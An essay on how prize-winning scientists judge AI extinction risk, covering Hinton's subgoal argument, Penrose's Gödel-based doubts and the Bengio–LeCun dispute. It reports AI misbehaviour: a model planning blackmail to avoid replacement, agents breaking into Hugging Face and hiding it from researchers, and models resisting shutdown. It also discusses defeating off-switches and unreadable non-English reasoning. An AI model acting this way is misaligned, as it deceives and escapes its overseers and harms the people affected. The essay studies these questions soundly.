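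Hinton told CNN that anyone who puts a probability on the risk from advanced AI is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reported. In a podcast interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he said that no one can estimate the probability and described both Yann LeCun's confidence that we are safe and Yudkowsky's confidence that we are doomed as extreme.

He gives a number to convey that the risk is serious, even though nobody knows exactly how serious. According to Ajker Patrika, a Bengali-language newspaper, he told the Guardian in October 2026 that if somebody tells you a bus has a 10% chance of crashing, you don't get on.

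Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had attacked Hinton's figure a few days earlier. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, as quoted in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Huang is right about that, and Hinton had already said much the same. But Huang has put the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at 0%, which is no more scientific and far more confident. Hinton replied, in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, that Huang has a large financial interest in fast progress. That may be a reason to discount Huang's opinion, but it doesn't support Hinton's figure.

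### Why Hinton thinks AI might get rid of people

The numbers are guesses, but Hinton has an argument for taking the danger seriously, and it has changed little since 2023.

In *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), an interview on the One Decision podcast, Hinton explained how an AI can derive new goals from the one its makers gave it. He compared this to someone who wants to get from Britain to North America and first has to get to an airport. Some subgoals help with almost any task. An AI can't finish its job if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It can also get more done if it controls more money, computers and people. An AI can arrive at these subgoals without anyone programming in a desire for survival or power. In 2023, according to MIT Sloan, Hinton said his "big worry" was that someone would give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals,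 and noted that some of them could already do it.

A familiar version of this worry is that a machine will take its instructions too literally. Hinton thinks greater intelligence may solve that problem. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported an example from Hinton's interview with the Atlantic, in which an AI has to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they would have a better world to live in.

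A system that understands people perfectly may still treat them as obstacles. Hinton thinks a very benevolent superintelligence would push humans aside only when it had to, but that if it were much smarter than us, it would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

For evidence, Hinton likes to cite a test in which an AI read a fictional engineer's emails, learned that he was having an affair and was about to replace it, and planned to blackmail him. In a session covered by Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton pointed out that nobody had trained the AI to do this. Anthropic's researchers had invented the situation and deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The test is therefore good evidence that a model can arrive at self-preservation as a subgoal, but poor evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

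The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence, because nobody set out to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were asked to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and they cooperated to break into Hugging Face's systems and hid what they did from researchers. METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. This is the sort of subgoal Hinton describes, though it is very different from wanting to get rid of people.

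Hinton takes seriously the idea of simply switching off a dangerous AI, but doubts that it would work on a system much more intelligent than its operators. Such a system could talk the people in charge of the switch out of using it, and he thinks AI is already about as persuasive as a person. The system might also interfere with the switch itself, since by then it would be deciding which jobs run in which data centres.

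All of this depends on AI becoming much more intelligent than people. Hinton expects that partly because of how digital systems share what they learn. A neural network's knowledge consists of the strengths of its connections, which are numbers. Engineers can therefore run a thousand identical copies on different computers and feed each one different data. Each copy calculates how its connections should change, and then all of them adopt the average of the changes, so every copy learns from all thousand sets of data.

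People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences and hope the student's brain adjusts, and a sentence carries very little information compared with billions of connection strengths. Geoffrey Hinton explained in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* that this is why digital intelligence may have an unexpected advantage over ours.

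Networks with different designs can still learn from each other through distillation, in which a small network is trained to match the predictions of a large one. Hinton finds it more worrying that AI systems might develop their own languages. Many current models reason in English before they answer, so people can read their reasoning and sometimes catch a bad plan. Hinton wouldn't be surprised if models stopped using English, and then nobody would know what they were thinking.

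Sharing knowledge makes AI more capable but not more hostile, so on its own it is as much a reason to hope for new medicines as to fear extinction. It is frightening only when combined with the argument about subgoals.

Hinton also says he can think of only one example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother. Outside that case, he expects the more intelligent being to be in control, with AI manipulating people as easily as an adult can bribe a child. "We'll be the three-year-olds," he said in an interview that ZME Science covered.

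I think this is the weakest part of his case, or at least the part that it is easiest to resist.

The animals in such comparisons evolved separately, each with its own drives for food, safety and offspring, and nobody designed the clever ones to serve the less clever. The lack of examples is therefore weak evidence about whether designers could succeed, although it is a fair reason not to assume that control will be easy.

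None of these steps produces a figure of 10 or 20%. A reader could accept all of them and still put the chance of extinction at 2% if they think engineers will probably find a solution, or at 90% if they think engineers probably won't.

### Mothers and babies

Hinton bases his proposed remedy on his one example, a mother and her baby. He thinks that efforts to keep people dominant over AI will fail once it is smarter than its creators. He would rather give it something like "maternal instincts", so that it cares about people even though it could overpower them. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he told Rogelberg. In September 2026, he said in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* that we should spend a lot of money on finding out whether we can create AIs that "will always like us more than they like themselves".

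Hinton says he doesn't know how to give AI "maternal instincts". They are still a research aim, and nobody has a method for producing them. Developers write the code that determines how a neural network learns, but not what it learns, so Hinton compares their control over it to a parent's control over a child. Setting a good example might help, but he complains that companies train chatbots on everything they can find on the web, including the diaries of serial killers. In November 2026 he told Channel 4 News that AI should learn to behave well instead of pursuing its goals regardless of the consequences, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, a Bulgarian report.

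Another difficulty is that people aren't in charge even if the remedy works. Babies get much of what they want, but they don't decide where the family lives. If a permanent loss of human control counts as an existential catastrophe, a world in which kindly machines look after us forever might be one. Hinton seems willing to accept such a world if it means humanity survives. This possibility also affects how to read his estimates, because a takeover by motherly machines would fall within the 10 to 20% he gave CBS in 2025, but not within the 10% he discussed on Newsnight.

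Hinton wants governments to act. In a telephone interview on the day he won the Nobel Prize (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024), he said governments could force the big companies to spend far more on safety research. Two years later, after a briefing for senators, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He wants independent evaluators to test new models, and says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

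His emphasis on whether to slow AI development has shifted. In July 2025 he saw no chance of stopping it, because AI has so many good uses and no country would let others inspect its servers. He put his hope in research on benevolent AI, and thought even rival governments could cooperate on it because none of them wants an AI to take over. Three months later he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and by September 2026 he was arguing that development should slow down. These positions are compatible, because superintelligence is only one kind of AI and a person can support a ban without expecting it to happen.

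Hinton had been warning about AI for well over a year when he won the Nobel Prize. He hoped the prize would make him "more credible" on a different subject, his claim that language models really understand what they are saying. More recently he has described speaking out as a duty that comes with his reputation. He told the Guardian that he isn't a "doomer". He thinks AI could lead to a wonderful future, but also that we might have been better off never developing it.

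### Hopfield, Wilczek, Mather and Parisi

John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 prize with Hinton, is also worried but has been much less specific. He signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in March 2023, a year and a half before he became a laureate. On the day of the award he told reporters at Princeton that he was "very unnerved by something which has no control".

Hopfield's concern came from physics, where many simple parts can interact to produce properties that nobody would predict from the parts alone. He feared that something unwanted might be hidden in large AI systems in the same way. He compared AI to ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is invented to help soldiers cross muddy ground but ends up freezing the world's oceans. Hopfield used the story to show that a technology can have consequences no one intended, though it is also very nearly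 a story about extinction. He asked for a better understanding of how AI works and did not give a probability of extinction.

Frank Wilczek has a longer record on the subject than Hinton. He shared the 2004 prize with David Gross and David Politzer for explaining how the force that holds quarks together behaves. In May 2014 he published an article in the Independent with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Many newspapers treated it as Hawking's warning alone. The four wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and that it "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

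Frank Wilczek, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, wrote a 2014 article about advanced AI with Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. Such a machine might repeatedly improve its own design, and could outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people can't even understand. They thought AI's long-term impact would depend on whether anyone could control it at all. They also complained that hardly anyone outside a few small nonprofits was doing serious research on the problem.

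In the article, Wilczek endorses the view that AI might end human history and that the danger deserves more attention, which is close to the 2023 sentence on extinction. The article gives no probability. It predates ChatGPT and Hinton's change of mind by years, so Wilczek can't have been following Hinton. But he did have some connection to the campaign, since he served on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. In October 2025 he signed the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence.

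John Mather, a NASA astrophysicist who shared the 2006 prize for measuring the radiation left over from the Big Bang, signed it too. In "It's Going to Be a Wild Ride", a short 2015 essay for the website Edge, he argued that no known law of nature forbids true general AI and that, with so much money behind it, it would probably arrive fairly soon. The essay is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and his signature adds support for a ban under present conditions, but neither is an estimate of the risk of extinction.

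Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 prize, signed the call for AI red lines in September 2025. His field is closer to AI than Mather's. Parisi worked out how to describe spin glasses, which are disordered magnetic materials with conflicting interactions between their atoms. Physicists later used his methods to calculate how many memories a Hopfield network can hold. He therefore understands the mathematics of some neural networks. But the call contains neither the word "extinction" nor a probability, so we can't tell from his signature whether he expects AI to escape human control.

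### Laureates with other concerns

Sheldon Glashow, who shared the 1979 prize for helping to unify two of the fundamental forces, signed the November 2026 statement about Anthropic, so he was judging one company, not the risk of extinction.

David Gross and Brian Schmidt are mainly worried about nuclear war. Both spoke at the annual meeting of laureates and young scientists in Lindau, Germany, in the summer of 2026. Gross estimated the chance of nuclear war at about 2% a year, twice as high as at the end of the twentieth century, and concluded that "the half-life of civilization is 34 years". A 2% annual chance does imply about a 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war for 34 years (0.98³⁴), and an 18% chance of nuclear war within ten years. The 18% figure falls inside Hinton's range, but it is for a different event, which people might survive.

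The discussion of AI at Lindau was about how it could make nuclear war more likely. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, the main speaker on this was W. E. Moerner, a chemistry laureate. He cited simulated war games in which AI models almost always escalated towards nuclear weapons, and insisted that at least two humans must take part in any decision to use them. 129 Nobel laureates now support the meeting's recommendations, which include keeping nuclear decisions under meaningful human control. The other three of the four recommendations are about nuclear testing and arms control, so it would be misleading to report this as 129 laureates warning about AI.

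Schmidt, who shared the 2011 prize for discovering that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, also took part in the Vatican meeting that July. He told Clarke that AI and nuclear weapons together made "a very complicated new space" and that bringing the different groups together had "clarified the risk". He didn't say how large he thought the risk was.

None of the four newest physics laureates is prominent in the debate about extinction from AI. John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis won the 2025 prize for showing quantum effects in electrical circuits large enough to hold in the hand, and Francis Halzen won in 2026 for work on neutrinos. Unless a signature or quotation turns up, it is fairest to treat them as having no recorded view rather than as disagreeing with Hinton.

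## Roger Penrose and other physics laureates who doubt machine intelligence

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at the University of Oxford, thinks that computers will never be intelligent, however powerful they become. He shared the 2020 Nobel Prize for showing that general relativity predicts black holes, but he had published his views on AI long before that, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His argument has three premises:

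1. Mathematical understanding isn't computation, as Gödel's theorem shows.
2. Understanding requires consciousness.
3. Intelligence requires understanding.

Computers only compute, so by the first premise they don't understand anything, and by the third they aren't intelligent. The argument would work without the premise about consciousness, which is meant to explain what computers lack. Someone who rejects the part about Gödel could still reach the conclusion from the other two premises, if they had separate reasons to think that computers aren't conscious.

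### Gödel's theorem

Mathematicians prove statements about whole numbers by applying rules of logic to axioms, which they accept without proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no system of axioms and rules can prove every truth of arithmetic if it proves only truths and a machine can check its proofs.

Gödel found a way to turn statements about proofs in the system S into statements about numbers, and used it to write a sentence, G, that amounts to "S cannot prove G". If S proved G, then G would be false. So if S proves only truths, it can't prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true. Adding G to the axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own, as the philosopher Wesley Wrigley explains in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*.

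Penrose focuses on how we know that G is true. In a 2012 podcast from the University of Oxford, he said that anyone who trusts the rules of S never to prove that two equals three can see that G is true, even though the rules can't prove it. "It's my very trust in the rules which enables me to transcend the rules," he said. He concluded that mathematicians don't work by following rules, and so aren't doing what a computer does. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*, described this as a half-century-old argument that Penrose adapted.

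Penrose likes to illustrate his argument with a theorem about a race between two procedures, one that makes a number bigger and one that subtracts from it. The theorem, which he sketched in a speech at a United Nations summit, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Opening Keynote* (2018), appears to be Goodstein's. The process starts with a whole number written using powers of 2, including in the exponents. Every 2 is changed to a 3, and then 1 is subtracted. The result is written using powers of 3, every 3 is changed to a 4, 1 is subtracted, and so on. Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, then 60. This sequence also reaches zero, but only after a number of steps that has more than 120 million digits.

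Goodstein's theorem is that every such sequence reaches zero. No computer could check this by running through the steps, and the standard axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove it. Penrose points out that a person with pencil and paper can still see why it must be true. But mathematicians can also prove the theorem from stronger axioms about infinite sets, and a computer can check that proof. The example therefore shows a limit of the standard axioms of arithmetic, but not that human understanding is beyond any computer, as Penrose claims.

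### Do we know that our own reasoning is consistent?

The main objection to the first premise is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if S is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself, then G is true. A computer working within S can usually prove that conditional statement too. A person can do more than the computer only by knowing that S is consistent.

Most mathematicians are confident that simple formal systems are consistent. But to show that human thought isn't computation, Penrose has to apply Gödel's theorem to a system that captures everything mathematicians can reliably work out. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) objected in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that if our minds did run on such a system, we couldn't identify it by introspection. We might not recognise it if we saw it written down, let alone know that it was consistent. Experts have been wrong about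 consistency before. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

Penrose cannot believe that we do mathematics by following an unknown and very complicated algorithm, because natural selection had no reason to give us one. In his 2018 speech he described a cartoon in which a tiger is about to pounce on a mathematician trying to prove something, while our other ancestors build houses and mammoth traps. He thinks evolution favoured general understanding, and mathematical ability came with it. A critic can accept all of this and still argue that general understanding is itself a computation. Modern AI makes this easier to believe, since neural networks run on calculations so complicated that even their developers usually can't explain how they reach an answer.

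Alan Turing answered the argument from Gödel by saying that people make mistakes, so they aren't consistent systems. Penrose replied in the podcast that mistakes can hardly be what makes us superior to computers, because it is easy to build a computer that makes them. That is true, but it doesn't quite meet the objection, because Turing's point can be used to deny that we are superior at all.

Penrose's most careful attempt to deal with these problems is an argument in *Shadows of the Mind* that he thought nearly all his critics had missed. It runs as follows:

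1. Suppose that a system F contains every method of proof that humans could ever use. Call this supposition "I am F".
2. Human methods of proof lead only to truths, so F must be reliable. So must F′, which is F with the extra axiom "I am F".
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, but F′ can't prove it.
4. I have just worked out that this sentence is true, using only the supposition that I am F. That is the kind of reasoning F′ was supposed to contain.
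5. So I can do something that F′ can't, and I am not F after all.

This version doesn't require anyone to know which system they are. They only have to suppose that they are F and see what follows. But in step 2 they still have to trust their own reasoning completely, and Chalmers argued that this trust is what produces the contradiction. A reasoner who is certain of its own reliability reaches a contradiction whether or not it is a computer, so the contradiction is no evidence that it isn't a computer.

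Penrose (1996), replying in *Psyche* to Chalmers and eight other commentators, said that a reasoner's belief in its own reliability leads to contradiction only if the reasoner may make any statement it likes. He restricted his argument to statements that a given computation will never stop. He gave the example of a reasoner that correctly judges every such statement and has this belief without contradiction.

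The reply shows that complete self-trust isn't always contradictory. But Penrose's imaginary reasoner, unlike mathematicians, is right by definition. He would need a further reason to think human beings, even idealised ones, can know they are reliable in the same way. In the same reply, he accepted several technical corrections from the logician Solomon Feferman but said they left the main argument untouched.

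### Understanding, consciousness and intelligence

The other two premises are mostly about what words mean. At the 2018 summit Penrose said he wouldn't like to define intelligence, understanding or awareness, but he thought their normal use connects them. He found it odd to call a device intelligent if it understood nothing, or to say it understood something if it wasn't aware of anything. He suggested "artificial cleverness" as a better name for AI. The Polish site Interia's *Noblista o swoich wątpliwościach AI* covered an interview in which he compared today's systems to mathematics students who are clever enough to repeat what they have learned without understanding it.

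Many computer scientists use the words "awareness" and "understanding" differently from Penrose. John McCarthy, who won the Turing Award in 1971, reviewed Penrose's book and argued that programmers can build awareness and understanding into a program (McCarthy, 1995, *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*). Geoffrey Hinton, Penrose's fellow physics laureate, says that language models already understand what they are saying.

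People who worry about superintelligence usually define intelligence by performance. It doesn't matter to them what, if anything, such a system experiences. Even if Penrose is right about what the word "intelligence" means, they could still worry about extreme artificial cleverness.

Penrose has two replies to this. He told Patel (1995), in *The ascendancy of man*, that a computation has no use or meaning until somebody understands what it is for. This may be right, but a machine can work without understanding its purpose, as a burglar alarm does. His better reply is that understanding affects performance. He designed a chess position that a person with some insight can handle, but Fritz, a strong chess program, made a stupid mistake in it and lost. He also took part in Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a computer and a person and has to work out which is which.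 When he wrote "I believe we've met before", the computer could not give a sensible reply, as he recalled to Fink (2020), in *Roger Penrose's singular mind*.

A chatbot today would have no difficulty with that remark. Penrose had already conceded in 2018 that once a person sees what insight the chess program lacked, a programmer can often turn that insight into an algorithm, so the program won't repeat the mistake. He said that people could keep doing this, and called it an optimistic conclusion. He still denied that the program would understand anything, but it would behave more and more as if it did.

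Penrose thinks consciousness comes from physics that nobody yet understands, at the point where a quantum system stops being in several states at once and settles into one. In a 2019 talk, *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, he proposed that each such event carries a moment of "proto-consciousness", and that the brain organises vast numbers of them into experience. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff think this may happen in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. According to Nautilus, the usual reaction is that the theory is almost certainly wrong but Penrose is brilliant. He published it decades before his Nobel Prize, which counts against seeing it as a case of Nobel disease, the embrace of unsound ideas by prize-winners.

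The theory matters for AI risk because Penrose accepts that people might build a conscious device in a laboratory. The device needn't be biological, but it would have to use the missing physics, so he wouldn't call it a computer.

### What AI's proofs show

If Penrose is right, there should be some mathematics that people can do and computers can't. He said in the Oxford podcast that consciousness "actually does affect our behaviour", and that computation could never do the things we use consciousness for. AI's record in mathematics is relevant because this is a claim about what computers can do.

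On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The problem, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open for 167 years. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The organisation that develops Lean checked and confirmed the proof the next day. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* reports that OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers with results from one of its models a month before Alpöge's announcement.

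In 1996, Penrose restricted his argument to statements that a certain computation never stops. Mathematicians can rewrite the Riemann hypothesis as a statement of this type.

Still, the proof doesn't show that Claude is conscious, contradict Gödel's theorem, or refute Penrose's first premise. Whatever rules a computer follows, there are truths it can't prove, but the Riemann hypothesis turned out not to be one of them. Penrose's claim is about what people could understand in principle, so no list of computers' successes can settle it.

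It does undermine the hope that a lack of understanding will stop computers from doing original work. Fink drew that conclusion from Penrose's chess examples in 2020, writing that machines seemed unlikely to surprise us with original insights, but they have done so in the six years since.

Penrose could reply that Alpöge supplied the understanding and Claude the cleverness. Some mathematicians make a similar distinction. At a conference in the spring of 2026, Terence Tao proposed judging a proof by whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that we may soon outsource thinking but can't outsource understanding (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, 2026). But they were talking about whether people understand what a machine has proved. The Riemann proof is too long for any person to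 read. If nobody understands all of it, and Claude understands nothing, then a lot of difficult mathematics happened without understanding.

Penrose doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the proofs of 2026. Online videos that appear to show him doing so may be fake, because at least one YouTube channel uses an AI-generated Penrose to explain physics, as the Physics Forums member .Scott complained in *Not Penrose*.

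### Would a machine without understanding be safe?

The argument about loss of control doesn't require the AI to feel anything at any step. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents was equally harmful whether or not the agents were conscious. Misuse by humans requires even less of the AI, because a terrorist who knows what a pathogen is for can supply all the understanding himself.

To conclude that computers can't take over because they aren't intelligent, Penrose also has to assume that nothing without conscious understanding could outmanoeuvre people. He saw this as early as February 1990, when he reviewed a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec for The New York Review of Books. Moravec expected robots to match humans within forty years and then surpass them. Penrose agreed that computers will almost inevitably "become our masters" if human thought is only computation. But he expected them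 to "always remain subservient" if our minds do something that no computation can.

He also discussed a view he associated with the philosopher John Searle, that a computer could imitate everything the brain does without being conscious. If Searle is right, Penrose wrote, computers could still take over, and the world would end up "ruled by insentient robots". So he didn't think a lack of consciousness makes computers safe. He was reassured by the stronger claim that computers can't even imitate what conscious people do.

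Gödel's theorem offers little support for that stronger claim in the situations that matter. An AI doesn't have to recognise that its own Gödel sentence is true to copy itself, design a virus or lie to its operators. Penrose himself compared much of what computers do to the work of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that lets a pianist play fast without thinking about each finger, and such unconscious skill can be very effective.

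Penrose's argument should still lower a reader's estimate of extinction risk somewhat, if they find it at all plausible. Suppose a reader puts the chance of extinction through loss of control at 10% if Penrose is wrong, and at zero if he is right about everything, including the claim about imitation. If they give him a one in four chance of being right, their estimate falls to 7.5% (0.75 × 10%).

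### What Penrose has said about takeover

Penrose has spoken about AI takeover several times. Apart from the 1990 review, his firmest rejection is in the 1995 interview with Patel. He said the idea of computers taking over the world was "unreal" and based on an incorrect theory, and that he wasn't rejecting it because he didn't want it to happen.

Even in 1990, Penrose had one worry about software that wasn't intelligent. Moravec had described how computer viruses might mutate and evolve by natural selection, outside normal human control, and seemed to look forward to it. Penrose found this calm alarming and thought it almost inconceivable that anyone could trust such a process.

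Penrose came closest to discussing extinction at the 2018 summit, when an audience member asked about Stephen Hawking's fear that AI threatened our existence. According to ITU's rough live captions, Penrose answered that it "would become a worry" if people made devices that go beyond computers and use the physics behind consciousness. He thought this was far in the future and wondered, without naming a cause, whether the human race would survive long enough to get there.

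Penrose made all of these remarks before he became a laureate. The interview with Fink appeared in the *Spectator* in December 2020, just after he received the Nobel Prize. In it, he doubted that there would ever be a technological singularity, by which Fink meant the moment when machines achieve general intelligence. He joked that the dates experts predicted for it had already passed and that the experts kept moving them. His big concern was that "people will believe machines actually understand things".

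He returned to this in *Gödel's theorem debunks the most important AI myth*, a February 2025 video interview by This Is World. According to TubeGraph, a website of machine-written video summaries, he said that the greatest risk from AI is people believing that machines are conscious, and that the risk would be greater still if the machines were conscious. Interia likewise reported that he doesn't rule out machines becoming conscious one day, and that he fears that day. Windows Central quoted him as saying that today's devices won't be conscious "unless they bring new ideas". Interia took "they" to mean the machines, in which case the 2026 proofs might count as a step towards consciousness. But he may well have meant the people who build the machines, which would fit his view that consciousness needs new physics.

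None of these statements contains a probability. Penrose belongs among the laureates who reject a premise of many warnings, that computers can become more intelligent than people. He has also rejected the idea that computers will take over, though his clearest statements are more than thirty years old. Listing him as a laureate who says that AI can't cause human extinction would go too far, because he hasn't ruled out misuse and he finds the prospect of conscious machines worrying.

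### Other physics laureates

Few other physics laureates seem to share Penrose's doubts, at least in public. Most have no well-known position on AI risk. Frank Wilczek and John Mather reach the opposite conclusion, as they see nothing in the known laws of nature to prevent thinking machines. Penrose would say that those laws are incomplete and that the missing part is essential to thought.

According to TubeGraph, Penrose also questioned whether the work that won Hinton and Hopfield the 2024 prize was physics, and saw it more as technological progress. Other physicists may share that doubt, but it concerns what the prize is for, and a person could hold it and still fully agree with Hinton's warnings. The best-known sceptic of those warnings with a comparable prize, Yann LeCun, is a computer scientist who does expect machines to become smarter than people.

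Eminent scientists often say that AI can't replace them, and readers can easily mistake this for a view about danger. The speakers at the Stanford conference, who included three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, broadly agreed that humans still have to define the right concepts and decide which questions matter. A physics laureate might say the same about physics. But an AI that relied on people to decide which questions were worth studying could still help someone make a biological weapon. It is also possible that AI could replace every physicist and be harmless, if people kept control of it.

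## How prize-winning computer scientists divide

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried about that "at all". A headline can therefore truthfully report that Turing Award winners fear extinction while leaving out LeCun, who shared their prize. Since all three hold the award, readers have to look at their arguments to judge who is right.

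### Bengio's case for worry

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, became alarmed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that he had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how anyone could solve the problem. In July 2023 he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome, a category broader than extinction, at about 20%.

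Bengio used a smaller number in April 2026, when he told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he couldn't sit and watch a world in which "even a 1% chance that we all die" is plausible. He was explaining how small a risk would be enough to make him act, rather than estimating the risk. Someone who thought the risk was 30% could say the same thing, so it would be a mistake to list Bengio's p(doom) as 1%.

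Bengio thinks AI systems pick up goals that nobody gave them, and that this happens in both main stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate what people write. People want to stay alive, so the model may learn to act as if it does too. He says some models even act to protect other AIs from shutdown. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model gets rewards for responses that people rate highly, so it learns to win good ratings, which is not always the same as doing what people want.

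Hinton's argument about subgoals is similar, but it applies only when staying switched on helps an AI finish its task. If Bengio is right about imitation, a model could resist shutdown even when staying on doesn't help it do anything. He told the World Economic Forum that developers will want to replace old systems with better ones, and that an AI that understood this might try to escape. If it could copy itself to many computers, people "could not just pull the plug".

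Bengio proposes a solution he calls Scientist AI. Language models learn to predict what a person would write next, but he wants to train a model to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Developers could use mostly the same data with different labels. A mathematical proof or a measurement would count as a fact, while an ordinary web page would count only as evidence that somebody wrote it. If people have written thousands of pages asserting that the Earth is flat, the model should look for the best explanation of why they did so and conclude that they have a false belief.

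Like a weather forecast, such a model would have no goals. Developers could first use it to check the actions of other AIs. Suppose an agent is about to send a file to an outside server. The model estimates the probability that this will cause serious harm, and the software blocks the action if that probability is above a limit the developers chose, say one in a million. Later they could turn the model itself into an agent by asking it which action would most probably achieve the user's goal safely.

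Bengio says he can show mathematically that, under certain training conditions, such a system has a vanishingly small chance of doing harm of its own accord. He had not yet published the proof when he spoke to Wiblin. Even if the proof is correct, a company might not be able to meet its conditions in a real system. Critics also think the idea may arrive too late. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio launched in 2025 to develop it, had raised about $35 million by April 2026, while a model as large as the best commercial ones would cost billions. Canada and Germany have since committed CAN$300 million, according to Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat*.

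This work explains how Bengio could tell Goldman in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" and still tell CBS News in November that "we're racing towards huge dangers". He thinks a safe design is possible, but the leading companies are building something else. In February he told Transformer that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks.

Bengio has also changed his mind about which catastrophe is most likely. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is "probably even more likely" than loss of control, because he now sees a way to prevent the latter. His mathematical guarantee doesn't cover people who misuse a safe AI or deliberately remove its safeguards. His recent warnings are therefore partly about a permanent dictatorship, which would be terrible but isn't extinction.

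Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* that Bengio feared machines with "preservation goals". The article appeared in October 2025, three months before Bengio announced his new optimism, but Fortune later displayed it with the date 12 May 2026. A reader who relied on that date would wrongly think that Bengio had become hopeful in January and lost hope by May.

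### LeCun's case for calm

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to language models. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026, in Korean). He thinks that outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He expects progress to be gradual and spread over many fields, so that no AI with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule us. He said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

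LeCun also has an older argument about motives, which he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that intelligence doesn't produce such drives by itself. AI didn't evolve, so on this view it won't want to take over unless somebody builds it to.

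LeCun considers any p(doom) a wild guess, but told Axios that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". His other remarks make it clear that he isn't concerned, but this one alone doesn't. Someone could put the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century at 5% and the chance of doom from AI at a tenth of that, and 0.5% would still be high enough to justify a lot of work on reducing it.

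### Where Bengio and LeCun part

Bengio and LeCun interpret recent incidents with AI agents very differently. In September 2026, Bengio said the summer's events showed that companies are building AIs that have "their own goals" and "can escape". LeCun said the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents. He considers such incidents "totally preventable".

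LeCun is probably right that a better sandbox would have prevented the break-in. But a leaky sandbox only explains how the agents got out, not why they tried. Nobody had asked them to attack another company. Bengio's phrase "their own goals", though, makes the agents sound more independent than they were. They seem to have pursued a goal connected to their task, by means that nobody wanted. Bengio expects reinforcement learning to produce this behavior, which requires no drive to dominate anyone.

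They also disagree about how close superintelligence is. International Business Times Australia quoted Bengio as saying that he once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and now thinks it might take just a few years. LeCun thinks language models can't get there because they don't understand the physical world well enough. He wants machines that can predict what will happen next in their surroundings, as people do, so that they can handle situations they haven't been trained for.

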